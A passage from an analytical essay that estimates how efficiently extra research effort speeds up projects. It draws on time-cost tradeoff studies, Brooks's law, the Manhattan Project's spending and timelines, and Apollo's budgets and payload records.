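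A hurried project may pay overtime rates or outbid other employers for scarce specialists, which raises its cost without adding research. The measured ε is then too high, and the λ calculated from it is too low.

### The objection that speed saves money

Not everyone accepted that finishing sooner costs more. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's ballistic missile program, told an informal meeting in the early 1960s that the quickest approach was also the least expensive. Thomas Marschak, an economist at the RAND Corporation, published theorems in 1967 suggesting that parallel paths could produce the expected tradeoff between time and cost, but that there could be important exceptions. Nelson's comparison of one prototype with two is such an exception.

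Scherer thought that Schriever had overhead in mind, meaning the offices, test ranges and support staff that a project pays for every month until it ends. Peck and Scherer had allowed for this with a curve on which cost falls as a slow project speeds up, reaches a minimum, and then rises. If a project pays a fixed overhead each month on top of its research, its total cost is lowest when monthly research spending equals overhead divided by ε, which is 1.5 times overhead if λ is 0.6. A project that spends less than this on research each month would save money by going faster, so Schriever could be right about thinly funded projects while Peck and Scherer were right about well-funded ones.

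Overhead also biases estimates of λ, but upward, whereas rising wages bias them downward. Take a project with a true λ of 0.6 that spends three times as much on research as on overhead. Cutting its duration by one percent raises total cost by only 0.25 percent, because a shorter project also saves overhead. An estimate of λ based on that 0.25 percent that ignored overhead would be 0.8.

### What companies' projects show

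Scherer wrote in 1966 that the tradeoff between time and cost was exceptionally difficult to measure, since researchers can seldom repeat a project under controlled conditions. Economists have mostly relied instead on asking managers what a faster or slower version of a project would have cost. Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) studied 29 product innovations this way in *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision*. They examined what determines ε, how far companies overlapped the stages of their projects, and how actual durations compared with the most profitable ones, assuming throughout that the managers' estimates were correct.

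David Teece used data on twenty projects that set up manufacturing plants abroad with American technology. In *Time-Cost Tradeoffs* (1977), he found that faster projects cost more and that ε was higher for large projects and for technology nobody had yet used commercially. This pattern may matter more than any average for judging crash programs, because the atomic bomb and the Moon landing were both very large and very new. A higher ε means a lower λ, so a λ taken from ordinary industrial projects is probably too optimistic for such programs. This inference is loose, though, because setting up a plant abroad is mostly engineering and involves little research.

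A much larger sample gave the opposite result. *Time compression (dis)economies* (Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida, 2018) estimated ε for 459 oil and gas investment projects between 1997 and 2010. Going faster would have lowered the cost of about 88 percent of them, and on average finishing a month sooner would have saved $6.3 million. Taken literally, a negative ε converts to a λ above 1, which would mean that twice as many workers did more than twice the work. Schriever's point is a better explanation, because most of these projects ran more slowly than their cheapest schedule. Oil and gas construction has no technical uncertainty of the kind Nelson and Scherer described, so the result is only weak evidence about the cost of speeding up research.

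Comparing different projects does not reveal ε either, because ε describes what happens when the same project runs at a different speed. *IR&D Project Data and Theories of R&D Investment* (Lichtenberg, 1988) used a Defense Department database of thousands of R&D projects that contractors had chosen and started themselves. Among basic research projects, one that took 1 percent longer used 1.27 percent more staff time. Among development projects, the increase was less than 1 percent. Longer projects probably used more staff time because they were more difficult. Treating the basic research figure as the effect of speed would imply that finishing a project sooner greatly reduces the staff time it needs, and the formula would give a λ of −3.7.

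Comparisons between companies reflect differences in skill as well as the cost of speed. Edwin Mansfield's *The Speed and Cost of Industrial Innovation* (1988) compared about 200 Japanese and American firms. The Japanese firms innovated substantially faster and more cheaply in some industries, notably machinery, but not in others, such as chemicals. They were much better at developing products from outside technology, but had no apparent advantage with technology they had developed themselves. A firm that is both faster and cheaper than its rival may just be better at the work, and it would still have to pay more to speed up.

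### Adding people to a late project

Extra people can even delay a project. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of an operating system at IBM, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a claim now known as Brooks's law. Newcomers have to learn the work, and teaching them takes time from the people already doing it. Communication becomes harder too, because the number of pairs of people who may need to talk grows much faster than the team. A team of 10 has 45 such pairs, and a team of 50 has 1,225.

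Suppose ten programmers each do one month of work per month, and five more join. For the first two months the newcomers produce nothing and take up half the time of five of the original programmers while they learn the project, so the team does 15 months of work instead of 20. After that it does 15 per month instead of 10. A project that had two months left when the newcomers joined now takes 2.3 months, and one that had four months left takes 3.7. In this example the law holds only for projects with less than three months left, and extra staff speed up longer ones. λ can therefore be negative for the first few months and high after that.

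A crash program that lasts for years has time to train people if it hires most of them early, but one that keeps doubling its staff always has a large share of newcomers. People may also learn less from the same experience when they gain it faster. *The origins of time compression diseconomies* (Srikanth, Anand and Stan, 2021) found that fertility clinics in the United Kingdom that built up their experience faster had lower success rates, and that the effect was larger for clinics that mainly treated complex cases. Treating patients isn't research, so this is only indirect evidence about research projects.

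### Small speed-ups and large ones

Nearly all of this evidence concerns modest changes in speed. The typical project in Lichtenberg's data employed about one full-time professional for 1.4 years. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida estimate the cost of finishing a single month sooner. In Nelson's example, building prototypes in parallel instead of in series raises monthly spending by less than half. Crash programs are far outside the range these studies cover.

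It is hard to estimate λ from small speed-ups. Finishing a project 10 percent sooner costs about 4 percent more if λ is 0.74 and 28 percent more if it is 0.3, and a change in overhead or a manager's mistaken guess could hide that difference. With a tenfold speed-up, the project costs 2.2 times as much if λ is 0.74 and 215 times as much if it is 0.3.

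## Did the Manhattan Project deliver what its increase in effort would predict?

The Manhattan Project raised effort far more sharply than any company in those studies did. In the summer of 1941, a few American university laboratories were studying nuclear fission on small government grants. By June 1944 the project employed about 125,000 people, and on July 16, 1945, it set off the first atomic bomb in the Trinity test in New Mexico. The prediction of Jones's equation for this increase depends on how much of the project's workforce and spending counts as research, and on when the bomb would have been built without them.

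### Fission research before the project

Late in 1938 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered that a uranium atom can split. Each split, or fission, releases neutrons that can split further atoms, so physicists soon saw that a chain reaction might power a bomb. President Franklin Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium in October 1939, but very little money followed. In February 1940 the Navy gave Columbia University $6,000, most of which the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard spent on graphite. In July 1941 the committee's chairman, Lyman Briggs, proposed spending $167,000. According to *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022), the government's new wartime research agency had only $6.2 million in 1940–41 for all its subjects, including fission.

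Grants understate the effort, because universities were also paying the professors and had already bought much of the equipment. Nobody seems to have made a reliable count of the scientists involved. A baseline of $0.2 million to $1 million a year leaves some room for these university costs, but it is a guess. Effort was also climbing quickly before any crash program began, so a baseline from late 1941 would be higher than one from early 1940.

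The start date is uncertain too. British physicists calculated in 1940 that a few kilograms of the right kind of uranium might make a bomb, and a British committee reported in 1941 that the project was feasible. Briggs locked the report in a safe, and the Australian physicist Mark Oliphant had to fly to the United States to tell the Americans about it. On October 9, 1941, Roosevelt agreed to speed up the work. According to *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of countries' wartime reactor work, the physicist Arthur Compton took charge of building reactors on December 6. The Army joined in the summer of 1942, but its first commander moved too slowly for his superiors, who replaced him with Leslie Groves that September.

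Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* warns that dating the project from the first fission research hides how sharply it changed direction in late 1942. Officials sometimes had reason to blur this change, because fear of a Nazi bomb was easier to defend than the later reasons for continuing. The project reached the Trinity test 3.8 years after Roosevelt's decision in October 1941 and 2.8 years after Groves's appointment.

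### What the money paid for

Nearly every account of the project's spending goes back to *The New World* (1962), the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, so agreement between later accounts is not an independent check on its figures. The two historians had access to classified files, but officials could change what they wrote, according to the website The President and the Bomb.

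In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) broke down the costs by site. Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium, raising its share of uranium-235, the rare form that sustains a fast chain reaction. Hanford, Washington, made plutonium, an artificial element that also works in a bomb. Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the weapons.

| Purpose | Cost to the end of 1945 | Share |
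|---|---|---|
| Three uranium enrichment plants at Oak Ridge | $1,005 million | 53% |
| Plutonium production at Hanford | $390 million | 21% |
| Oak Ridge headquarters and utilities | $156 million | 8% |
| Uranium, graphite and other materials | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos | $74 million | 4% |
| Other research and development | $70 million | 4% |
| Government overhead | $37 million | 2% |
| Clinton Laboratories, the research site at Oak Ridge | $27 million | 1% |
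| Heavy water plants | $27 million | 1% |

*Grouped from Wellerstein's figures, in dollars of the time. The total is $1,890 million.*

The cost lines that are plainly research (Los Alamos, Clinton Laboratories and other research and development) come to $171 million, or 9 percent of the total. Spending on the half-billion-dollar plants must also include some research, because their engineers had to work out processes that nobody had run at that scale. Hewlett and Anderson also split each line into "plant" and "operations" without defining either term. Wellerstein guesses that "plant" covers construction and other one-off costs, but it includes 91 percent of the research and development line, so the split cannot separate research from construction.

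Wellerstein describes the project as arguably more industrial production than science. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, made much the same point to Congress in 1945, saying that the bomb could not have been built without scientists but that scientists alone could not have built it.

Yearly spending figures are less complete than the totals. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* treats 1944 as the peak year and says that the yearly cost of each facility is apparently unknown. Stine's 2009 report for Congress, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, puts peak-year spending at 0.4 percent of GDP. US GDP was a little over $220 billion in 1944, so peak spending was about $0.9 billion.

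| Date | Money | People |
|---|---|---|
| February 1940 | Navy grant of $6,000 | a few university groups |
| July 1941 | proposal for $167,000 | a few university groups |
| June 1942 | plan for $90 million in the next fiscal year, $31 million of it for research and development | the Army begins to take over |
| 1944 | about $0.9 billion for the year | about 125,000 in June |
| End of 1945 | $1.89 billion spent in all | past the peak |

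*The 1944 sum is calculated from Stine's percentage.*

The number of workers is a poor measure of the research effort. *Manhattan Project employment graph 1942-1946* gives a total of around 600,000 people who ever worked for the project's contractors, nearly five times the peak workforce, because about one worker in six left every month. Most of those on site in 1944 were building the plants. In 1945 Oak Ridge had about 75,000 residents and Los Alamos 6,000, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*, but these counts include families.

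The surge factor therefore ranges from about 80 to 4,500. If research spending peaked in the same proportion as total spending, it reached about $80 million in 1944, which is 80 times a baseline of $1 million and 400 times a baseline of $0.2 million. Total spending of $0.9 billion is 900 or 4,500 times the same baselines. Research spending alone is closer to how economists measured research input when they estimated r, but total spending is closer to what it took to reach the goal, because Los Alamos could not have tested a bomb without Hanford's plutonium.

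### Five routes and two bombs

In the spring of 1942 the project's scientific leaders knew several ways to get bomb material and had not made any of them work at scale. They decided to try five:

- gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through fine barriers that lighter atoms cross slightly faster
- electromagnetic separation, which bends a beam of uranium atoms in a magnetic field
- centrifuges, which spin the gas so that the heavier atoms move outward
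- plutonium from reactors that use graphite to slow their neutrons
- plutonium from reactors that use heavy water for the same purpose

Scherer reports that each route was expected to cost about $100 million. Colonel James Marshall, the first Army commander, knew nothing about fission, but his deputy had just built an explosives plant for $128 million, and Marshall doubted that $90 million would pay for four atomic plants. He was right, since the gaseous diffusion plant alone cost $512 million, the electromagnetic plant $478 million and Hanford $390 million. Stine gives an early estimate of $148 million for the whole project, which had cost $2.2 billion by 1946.

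The project's leaders did no better at predicting which methods would succeed. In December 1941 they favored gaseous diffusion and centrifuges. By the following summer only the electromagnetic method seemed ready for construction, and in November 1942 they cancelled the centrifuge plant because the machines had proved intractable. Scherer counts four methods that lasted into production and says the rankings changed several times between 1940 and 1943.

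Oak Ridge eventually combined rival methods of enriching uranium. Engineers found that another method, thermal diffusion, could enrich it slightly and cheaply, and they fed the product into the gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic plants. Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called "best practices" for management* quotes the management scholars Sylvain Lenfle and Christoph Loch, who call this unplanned combination a breakthrough. They argue that the project worked by trial and error and kept its options open, which most project managers today would find alarming.

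Los Alamos also hedged, by working on two bomb designs. The simpler one was a gun that fired one piece of bomb material into another. As a back-up, a small group worked on implosion, in which shaped explosives squeeze a ball of material from all sides. In the spring of 1944 the laboratory learned that the gun would not work with reactor-made plutonium, which contains too much plutonium-240, a variety that splits by itself and would set the bomb off too early. Implosion became the first priority. The Trinity device and the Nagasaki bomb both used it, while the Hiroshima bomb was a uranium gun that nobody had tested beforehand.

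In hindsight, pursuing both the plutonium and uranium bombs saved surprisingly little time. The plutonium bomb exploded at Trinity on July 16 and the uranium bomb over Hiroshima on August 6, so either route alone would have produced the first explosion within three weeks of the actual date.

| Parallel effort | Cost | Time saved on the first explosion, with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Hanford, beside the uranium plants | $390 million | 21 days |
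| Uranium plants, beside Hanford | $1,005 million | none, since Trinity used plutonium |
| Thermal diffusion (part of the uranium plants) | $16 million | none at Trinity, though it brought the uranium bomb forward |
| Heavy water | $27 million | none, since graphite worked |
| Centrifuges | plant cancelled in 1942 | none |
| Early work on implosion | a small part of Los Alamos | 21 days at most, since the uranium bomb was nearly ready |

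*Calculated from the dates of the explosions and the costs above.*

The savings are small because two risky routes both succeeded on time. If Hanford's reactors had failed, or if implosion had needed another year, the uranium plants would have looked like an excellent investment. In 1942 nobody could tell which route would fail, so the parallel routes were valuable as insurance against delays, though those delays never happened. The money spent on this insurance still counts as effort, so it lowers λ, as it did in Scherer's 1966 model.

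Following only the plutonium route would have cost at most about $700 million, including all of the project's research, raw materials and overhead. The actual total was 2.7 times as much. If the extra routes cut the expected duration in half, the formula relating λ to the cost of finishing sooner gives a λ of 0.41. If they cut it by a quarter, λ is 0.22. Both time savings are guesses, and the calculation treats the uranium plants purely as insurance, although they also supplied a bomb.

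### Three ways to measure the result

The date of the first bomb is the simplest measure of output and the one the project's leaders cared about. Explosive energy per kilogram shows a much more dramatic change. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, writes that in 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT for its weight, that the best explosive in 1945 was 4,500 times as powerful, and that by 1960 the ratio was 5 million. *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* (2014), a study by AI Impacts, the research group she worked with, estimates that the earlier trend would have taken about 7,000 years to make this jump.

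Those 7,000 years come from a trend in chemical explosives, so they aren't a good estimate of how long the goal would have taken without the surge. Fission was a new source of energy that physicists had already found by 1939, and chemists could have kept improving TNT for centuries without learning anything about a uranium bomb. Using the 7,000 years anyway, with the surge factor of 900, gives an implied λ of 1.1, which is implausibly high.

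A third measure is cost. AI Impacts found no clear sign that nuclear weapons made explosive power cheaper, though it calls its evidence weak. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a post on an online forum, estimates that during the war a nuclear bomb cost about as much to make per ton of TNT equivalent as ordinary explosives did. Brookings counts four bombs by the end of the war, one of them unused. Dividing the project's whole cost among the four gives more than $400 million each. By 1950 the United States had more than 100 nuclear bombs, and the forum post estimates that killing people with them then cost about a tenth as much as firebombing. A crash program that ends with its first success has paid for a whole industry but made only a few products, so the surge looks worse if cost is measured in 1945 than if it is measured five years later.

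### When would the bomb have come otherwise?

No country kept fission research at its 1941 level until it produced a bomb, so the date when that level of research would have produced one has to be estimated from programs that were partly similar. Germany's is the closest. Its scientists started in 1939 and understood much of the physics, though they were wrong about several things. By 1945, after six years of laboratory work, they had no bomb. Wellerstein thinks the main reason was industrial, because the Germans never came close to turning a laboratory project into a production program.

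The other programs all succeeded, but each one was itself a surge, and each could learn from the Americans.

| Country | Start | First test | Years | Outside help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | October 1941 | July 1945 | 3.8 | British research, European refugees |
| Soviet Union | August 1945 | August 1949 | 4.0 | spies inside the Manhattan Project |
| Britain | January 1947 | October 1952 | 5.7 | scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
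| France | October 1945 | February 1960 | 14.3 | published physics |
| China | January 1955 | October 1964 | 9.8 | Soviet assistance in the early years |

*Start dates mark the government decision to build a bomb, except for France, where the date is the founding of its atomic energy commission, and the Soviet Union, where it is the expansion of an existing project.*

The Soviet case needs the most correction. *The atomic bomb* (2026) recounts that the Soviet government gave its project lower priority after the German invasion of 1941 and that Joseph Stalin ordered a rapid expansion after the Potsdam Conference in the summer of 1945. The four years from that expansion to the first Soviet bomb therefore leave out several years of preparation. Soviet scientists also closely copied the plutonium bomb from a stolen description. If the description saved two years, the program would have taken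 six years from the expansion without it, and more if the earlier years count.

Every program after 1945 also benefited from public proof, at Hiroshima, that a bomb would work. The American record gives a rough idea of how much time this saved. Nearly three years passed between the discovery of fission and Roosevelt's decision to speed up, in large part because administrators doubted that the work could succeed quickly. Adding two or three years to the French and Chinese figures brings them to about 17 and 12. Being much poorer than the United States would have slowed both countries, but spending far more than $1 million a year would have sped them up.

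A separate argument also suggests that the bomb was closer than the French record implies. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* asks why progress in explosives was so slow before the money arrived and so fast afterwards, given that the jump came from physics and not from funding. One answer it considers is that the government spent so much because it could already see a large prize. If so, the surge happened because the goal was near, and without the surge the bomb would have taken less time than any trend from before 1939 would imply.

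Any estimate of how long a bomb would have taken if the program had stayed at $1 million a year is a judgment. A low estimate is ten years from October 1941, which puts a bomb in 1951. A middle estimate is 20 years and a high one 50, because a program of that size could hardly have paid for Hanford.

### The implied λ

For a 900-fold surge in research effort, Jones's equation predicts progress about 8 times as fast if λ is 0.3 and 59 times as fast if it is 0.6, before the work gets harder. Solving the equation for λ gives the value that the project would need under each combination of assumptions.

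| Time without the surge | Research only, k = 80 | Research only, k = 400 | All spending, k = 900 | All spending, k = 4,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 20 years | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 50 years | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.31 |

*Calculated from the formula for implied λ, with a project lasting 3.8 years.*

Dating the project's start from Groves instead of Roosevelt raises these values by 0.04 to 0.07. The values depend more on whether effort is measured by research spending or total spending, and most on the assumed date of the bomb without the surge.

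Taken at face value, the table is evidence against high values of λ. With λ at 1, even the smallest surge factor would mean the bomb was 300 years away in 1941. With λ at 0.6, the exponent Davidson and Houlden use for all research inputs together, it was at least 53 years away, and 225 if all spending counts.

But the table assumes that fission research would have stayed at its 1941 level for decades, which is implausible for a field that had just discovered a new source of energy. If spending had instead started at $1 million a year and grown 30 percent a year, it would have reached $190 million a year after 20 years and totaled about $720 million, enough to pay for the plutonium route. The actual project spent roughly $1.75 billion up to August 1945, or about $460 million a year. Comparing these two paths gives a λ of 0.57, up from 0.27 with a constant baseline. λ would be 0.35 if the bomb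 had taken 15 years on the growing path, and 1 if it had taken a little over 23 years.

Given that last figure, the dates alone cannot rule out a λ of 1. The spending can rule it out, at least loosely. If λ were 1, going faster would cost nothing extra, but the project spent more than a billion dollars on routes that did not bring Trinity forward at all. This argument loses its force only if the uranium plants were worth building anyway, as a source of more bombs.

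Values of λ near zero also look wrong. With λ at 0.1 and a surge factor of 900, the bomb would have come by 1949 without any surge, after total spending of about $8 million, or about a fiftieth of what Hanford cost.

Between those extremes, the project is consistent with every value that forecasters use. The growth literature's average of 0.2 fits if the bomb was ten to twenty years away and effort would otherwise have stayed flat. The 0.3 to 0.4 that some modellers prefer fits a wide range of assumptions. The 0.6 for all inputs fits only if the bomb was very far away or effort would otherwise have grown quickly, and the second assumption is too reasonable to dismiss.

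The project's later stages also fit Trammell's idea of a ceiling on useful effort. After the leaders of Congress gave the War Department what Stine calls essentially a "blank check" in February 1944, the order of the steps limited the work, not money. Los Alamos could not learn that reactor plutonium would ruin the gun design until a reactor had made some, and it could not test an implosion bomb until Hanford had produced enough plutonium for one. The Soviet Union had a stolen design and knew it would work, but still needed four years after expanding its project to build a bomb, though the destruction of the war gave it other reasons to be slow.

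A ceiling would also make the implied λ in the table too low. If a tenth of the peak spending would have produced the bomb on the same date, the useful surge factor falls from 900 to 90, and the implied λ for a bomb 20 years away rises from 0.24 to 0.37.

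## Did Apollo deliver what its increase in effort would predict?

On May 25, 1961, President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade. Astronauts landed on July 20, 1969, about 8.2 years later. Apollo is easier to measure than the Manhattan Project because the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) reported its spending every year, engineers understood the physics from the start, and the Soviet Union was trying to reach the Moon at the same time. But as with the bomb, nobody knows when the goal would have been reached without the surge.

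### Spending and staff

NASA's own totals for Apollo's cost range from $19.4 billion to $25.4 billion. The low totals cover only NASA's research and development account, which leaves out launch sites, test stands and the salaries of NASA staff. In *A new accounting for Apollo*, Casey Dreier rebuilt the figures year by year from the agency's budget submissions to Congress and arrived at $25.8 billion.

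| Fiscal year | Apollo total | Saturn rockets | Spacecraft | Construction of facilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 57 | 57 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 299 | 175 | 0 | 53 |
| 1962 | 881 | 386 | 83 | 252 |
| 1963 | 2,001 | 758 | 364 | 561 |
| 1964 | 3,173 | 1,263 | 877 | 638 |
| 1965 | 3,197 | 1,434 | 1,010 | 215 |
| 1966 | 3,334 | 1,543 | 1,201 | 29 |
| 1967 | 3,375 | 1,374 | 1,275 | 45 |
| 1968 | 3,005 | 976 | 1,035 | 21 |
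| 1969 | 2,454 | 578 | 913 | 0 |
| 1970 | 1,934 | 487 | 779 | 0 |
| 1971 | 1,112 | 189 | 398 | 0 |
| 1972 | 775 | 158 | 120 | 0 |
| 1973 | 180 | 26 | 57 | 0 |

*Dreier's figures, in millions of dollars of the time. Each fiscal year ended on June 30. The total also includes operations, overhead and tracking stations.*

Apollo's spending in its peak year was 59 times the 1960 level but only 11 times the 1961 level. The comparison with 1960 is misleading because the program then consisted of little more than the first Saturn rocket. Broader measures are close to the factor of 11. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley 2023), a study of the program's economic effects, reports that NASA's whole budget rose from $744 million in 1961 to $5.9 billion in 1966, a factor of 8, or about 7 after inflation. NASA and its contractors together employed about 40,700 people in 1960 and 411,000 in 1965, a factor of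 10.

An older table on a NASA history website makes the surge in spending look far steeper than it was, so using it would give a very different answer. It lists no spending on the Saturn I rocket before fiscal 1964, though the rocket first flew in 1961. *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap* (Dreier, 2019) traces some of the table's other entries to a budget request for money that NASA apparently never spent.

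Apollo's accounts do not separate research from manufacturing. Rockets took 36 percent of the money, spacecraft 31 percent, development support and operations 12 percent, overhead 10 percent, construction 7 percent and tracking stations 4 percent. About four fifths of the total came from the research and development account, but that account also paid for building the rockets and spacecraft that flew. The workforce better shows how little of the effort was science. In 1965, universities employed only 1.7 percent of the people working on NASA's programs, and private companies employed about 90 percent.

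Counts of scientists and engineers exist for one part of NASA, the group that managed crewed spacecraft. American Spacecraft's *Personnel Growth* puts them at 329 in December 1960 and 1,514 in June 1963, or 4.6 times as many. The group had started with 35 in October 1958. After 1960 it grew more slowly than Apollo's budget, partly because contractors did most of the design work.

### What NASA already had in 1961

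NASA had been considering a crewed landing since 1959, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, and its studies from 1960 let it answer quickly when Kennedy asked in April 1961 whether the country could beat the Soviet Union to the Moon. Work on the rockets had already begun. The Army's rocket team under Wernher von Braun started on the Saturn I in 1958. The F-1, the engine that would lift the much larger Saturn V, began as an Air Force project in the mid-1950s, and in January 1959 NASA contracted Rocketdyne to develop it. By the end of June 1961, the government had committed $232 million to Saturn.

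Most of NASA's staff also came from older organizations. According to a NASA history hosted by The Black Vault, 49 percent of the agency's employees at the end of 1960 worked in laboratories inherited from its predecessor, a government aviation research agency founded in 1915. Another 33 percent worked at the Marshall Space Flight Center, home of von Braun's team.

Meanwhile, the armed forces were spending heavily on long-range missiles, which use much of the same technology. John Glenn, the first American to orbit the Earth, rode a converted Atlas missile in February 1962. If military rocket research counts as part of the effort before Apollo, the surge factor falls well below 11. A factor of 3 would be a reasonable guess, but it is only a guess, because missile programs are hard to separate from space programs.

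### How NASA saved time

In July 1962 NASA saved time by choosing lunar-orbit rendezvous, which made the task smaller. A small lander would carry two astronauts down to the Moon while the main ship stayed in lunar orbit, then rejoin it. Because the lander never had to carry the heat shield or the fuel for the trip home, a single Saturn V could launch everything. The alternatives were to land a whole ship on the Moon and fly it home, which required a rocket even bigger than the Saturn V, or to launch the parts on two Saturn Vs and join them in orbit around the Earth.

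A small team with a small budget could have had the same idea, and a slower program could also have used it. Counting the time it saved as an effect of extra effort would therefore make the estimate of λ too high.

NASA also cut the number of test flights. Rocket engineers usually flew a new first stage with dummy stages on top and added working stages one flight at a time. In late 1963 George Mueller, the head of NASA's crewed programs, ordered the Saturn V to fly with all its stages working from its first launch, which came in November 1967. On the second flight, in April 1968, the rocket shook violently and two upper-stage engines shut down, though according to Space Odyssey Hub it still reached orbit. The third Saturn V carried three astronauts around the Moon in December 1968.

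NASA overlapped the stages of development wherever it could, which saves time when the early guesses are right but makes mistakes more expensive to fix. It hired North American Aviation to build the main spacecraft in November 1961, eight months before deciding how to land. The company had to design the craft twice because the early version could not dock with a lander. In January 1967 a fire in one of the early capsules killed three astronauts during a ground test, and NASA did not fly a crew until October 1968.

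Extra money could not shorten every step. In 1962 unstable burning destroyed an F-1 engine on its test stand, and engineers needed more than two years of redesign and testing to fix the problem, partly by setting off small bombs inside running engines to see whether the flame would settle. The F-1 had no serious rival, whereas the government had paid for several competing ways to make the material for the atomic bomb. On the whole, Apollo gained speed much more by committing early to one design and overlapping the work than by following parallel paths.

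The order of the spending also fits Trammell's idea of a ceiling that rises as people build better tools. NASA built the launch pads, test stands and assembly buildings first. Construction took more than a quarter of the budget in fiscal 1962 and 1963, and by mid-1965, two years before the rocket first flew, NASA had committed 95 percent of its construction money. Total spending stayed between $3.2 billion and $3.4 billion from 1964 to 1967. The Planetary Society, which Dreier works for, says Apollo had the money it needed when it needed it. If so, the sequence of building and testing probably limited the pace in those years.

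### Payload before, during and after

The largest jumps in rocketry came before Apollo. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) looked for sudden breaks in 38 technology trends. The last break it found in the altitude record came in 1957. The last break in how fast a weapon could be sent across the Atlantic came the same year, when a Soviet missile was about 500 years ahead of the earlier trend.

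| Period | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 14 kg (Explorer 1) | 1,300 kg (Sputnik 3) |
| 1961–62 | 1,350 kg (Mercury capsule) | 4,700 kg (Vostok) |
| 1964–65 | 9,000 kg (Saturn I) | 12,200 kg (Proton) |
| 1966 | 20,000 kg (Saturn IB) | no larger rocket |
| 1967 | 118,000 kg (Saturn V) | no larger rocket |
| 1981 | 25,000 kg (Space Shuttle) | 20,000 kg (Proton) |

*Rounded weights to low Earth orbit. Figures are for actual satellites and capsules up to 1962 and for Proton in 1965, and for what the rocket could carry otherwise.*

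The American figures rose by a factor of almost 100 in the four years before 1962 and by a factor of 87 in the nearly six years that followed. In continuous terms, growth slowed from about 110 percent a year to about 80 percent even as effort rose tenfold. The earlier trend is a poor baseline, however, because the missiles behind it also came from a crash program. The United States also began with a tiny satellite when those missiles could already lift far more, so growth in the first four years mostly reflects catching up with existing hardware.

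Soviet rockets provide another comparison, since Soviet engineers had no such easy gains to make after 1961. The heaviest Soviet payload grew about 22 percent a year between Vostok in 1961 and Proton in 1965. At that rate, the Soviets would have matched the Saturn V in 1975, eight years after it first flew. The comparison is rough because it rests on two rockets and the Soviet program was also growing.

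After the landings, American payload fell. The last Saturn V launched the Skylab space station in 1973, and the Space Shuttle could carry only about a fifth as much. According to the Cato Institute, NASA flew only seven of its ten planned missions to the lunar surface, including one that aborted its landing, and cancelled the other three. *Old Space, New Space* (Gaetani and Whalley, 2026) reports that NASA's budget dropped from nearly 1 percent of GDP in 1966 to less than 0.2 percent by the late 1970s. Jones's equation allows progress to slow after effort falls but never to reverse. Payload could fall because it depends on the rockets a country keeps building, and the United States stopped building Saturn Vs even though the knowledge of how to build them survived in drawings and memories.

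Patents are a yearly measure that comes closer to knowledge, but they are no easier to interpret. NASA received 21 patents in 1961 and 256 in 1969, while its budget grew eightfold, which would imply a λ of 1.2. Yet when its spending fell by more than half, patents stayed between 150 and 300 a year, which would imply a λ near zero. Patents follow the work by several years, and NASA's rules on who owned an invention affected the count. Gaetani and Whalley find that the largest surge in space patents came in the 1990s, mostly in satellites and communications, long after the budget had shrunk.

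The cost per kilogram fell gradually over a much longer period. In *From Sputnik to starship*, Terzi and Nicoli (2026) estimate that the average cost of putting a kilogram into orbit fell from about $87,000 in 1960 to $3,900 in 2025, and by 21 percent with each doubling of the total weight ever launched. Including development, the Saturn V program cost about $80 billion in 2025 dollars, or about $52,000 a kilogram even if all 13 rockets that flew had carried full loads. Apollo quickly created a very large launch capacity, but NASA used it too few times to make it cheap.

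### The Soviet lunar program

The Soviet leadership approved a crewed Moon landing in 1964, three years after Kennedy's speech. The program had less money than Apollo and no single agency in charge. Rival design bureaus fought over which rocket to build, and the leading designer, Sergei Korolev, died in January 1966. The program's giant rocket, the N1, failed in all four launches between February 1969 and November 1972, and the government ended the program a few years later without a landing.

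The N1's engineers, like NASA's, tested all the stages together on the first flight. But NASA had built huge stands in Mississippi and Alabama where it could fire the Saturn V's complete first stage before launch. The Soviet program saved time and money by not building such a stand for the N1, so the 30 engines of its first stage first ran together in flight. Testing all the stages at once worked for NASA but failed for the Soviet program, which suggests that how much a hurried program can safely skip depends on the test facilities it has already built.

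Soviet accounts were secret and later cost estimates disagree, so a surge factor for the N1 would be unreliable. The Soviet Union had better rockets than the United States in 1961, but it still had not landed anyone on the Moon ten years after deciding to try. It is unclear how much of this failure came from spending less and how much from starting late and dividing the work among rivals.

### When would a landing have come otherwise?

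Jones's equation can predict when a landing would have happened if NASA had never sped up. A slower program would have reached the Moon once its yearly R^λ added up to Apollo's total for fiscal 1962 to 1969.

| λ | Spending stays at the 1960 level | Spending stays at the 1961 level | Spending grows 10% a year from 1961 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1978 | 1973 | 1972 |
| 0.3 | 1986 | 1976 | 1974 |
| 0.4 | 1998 | 1980 | 1975 |
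| 0.6 | 2040 | 1990 | 1979 |
| 1 | 2334 | 2033 | 1983 |

*Predicted year of the first landing, calculated from Dreier's yearly spending without adjusting for inflation.*

NASA's ten-year plan from late 1959 placed a landing some time after 1970. The plan assumed rising budgets, so it should be compared with the last column, where every value of λ is consistent with it. If spending would have grown anyway, even a perfectly efficient surge saves only 14 years and a very inefficient one saves three, so the landing date alone provides little evidence of how efficient the surge was.

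The same point appears when the calculation runs the other way, from an assumed date to λ.
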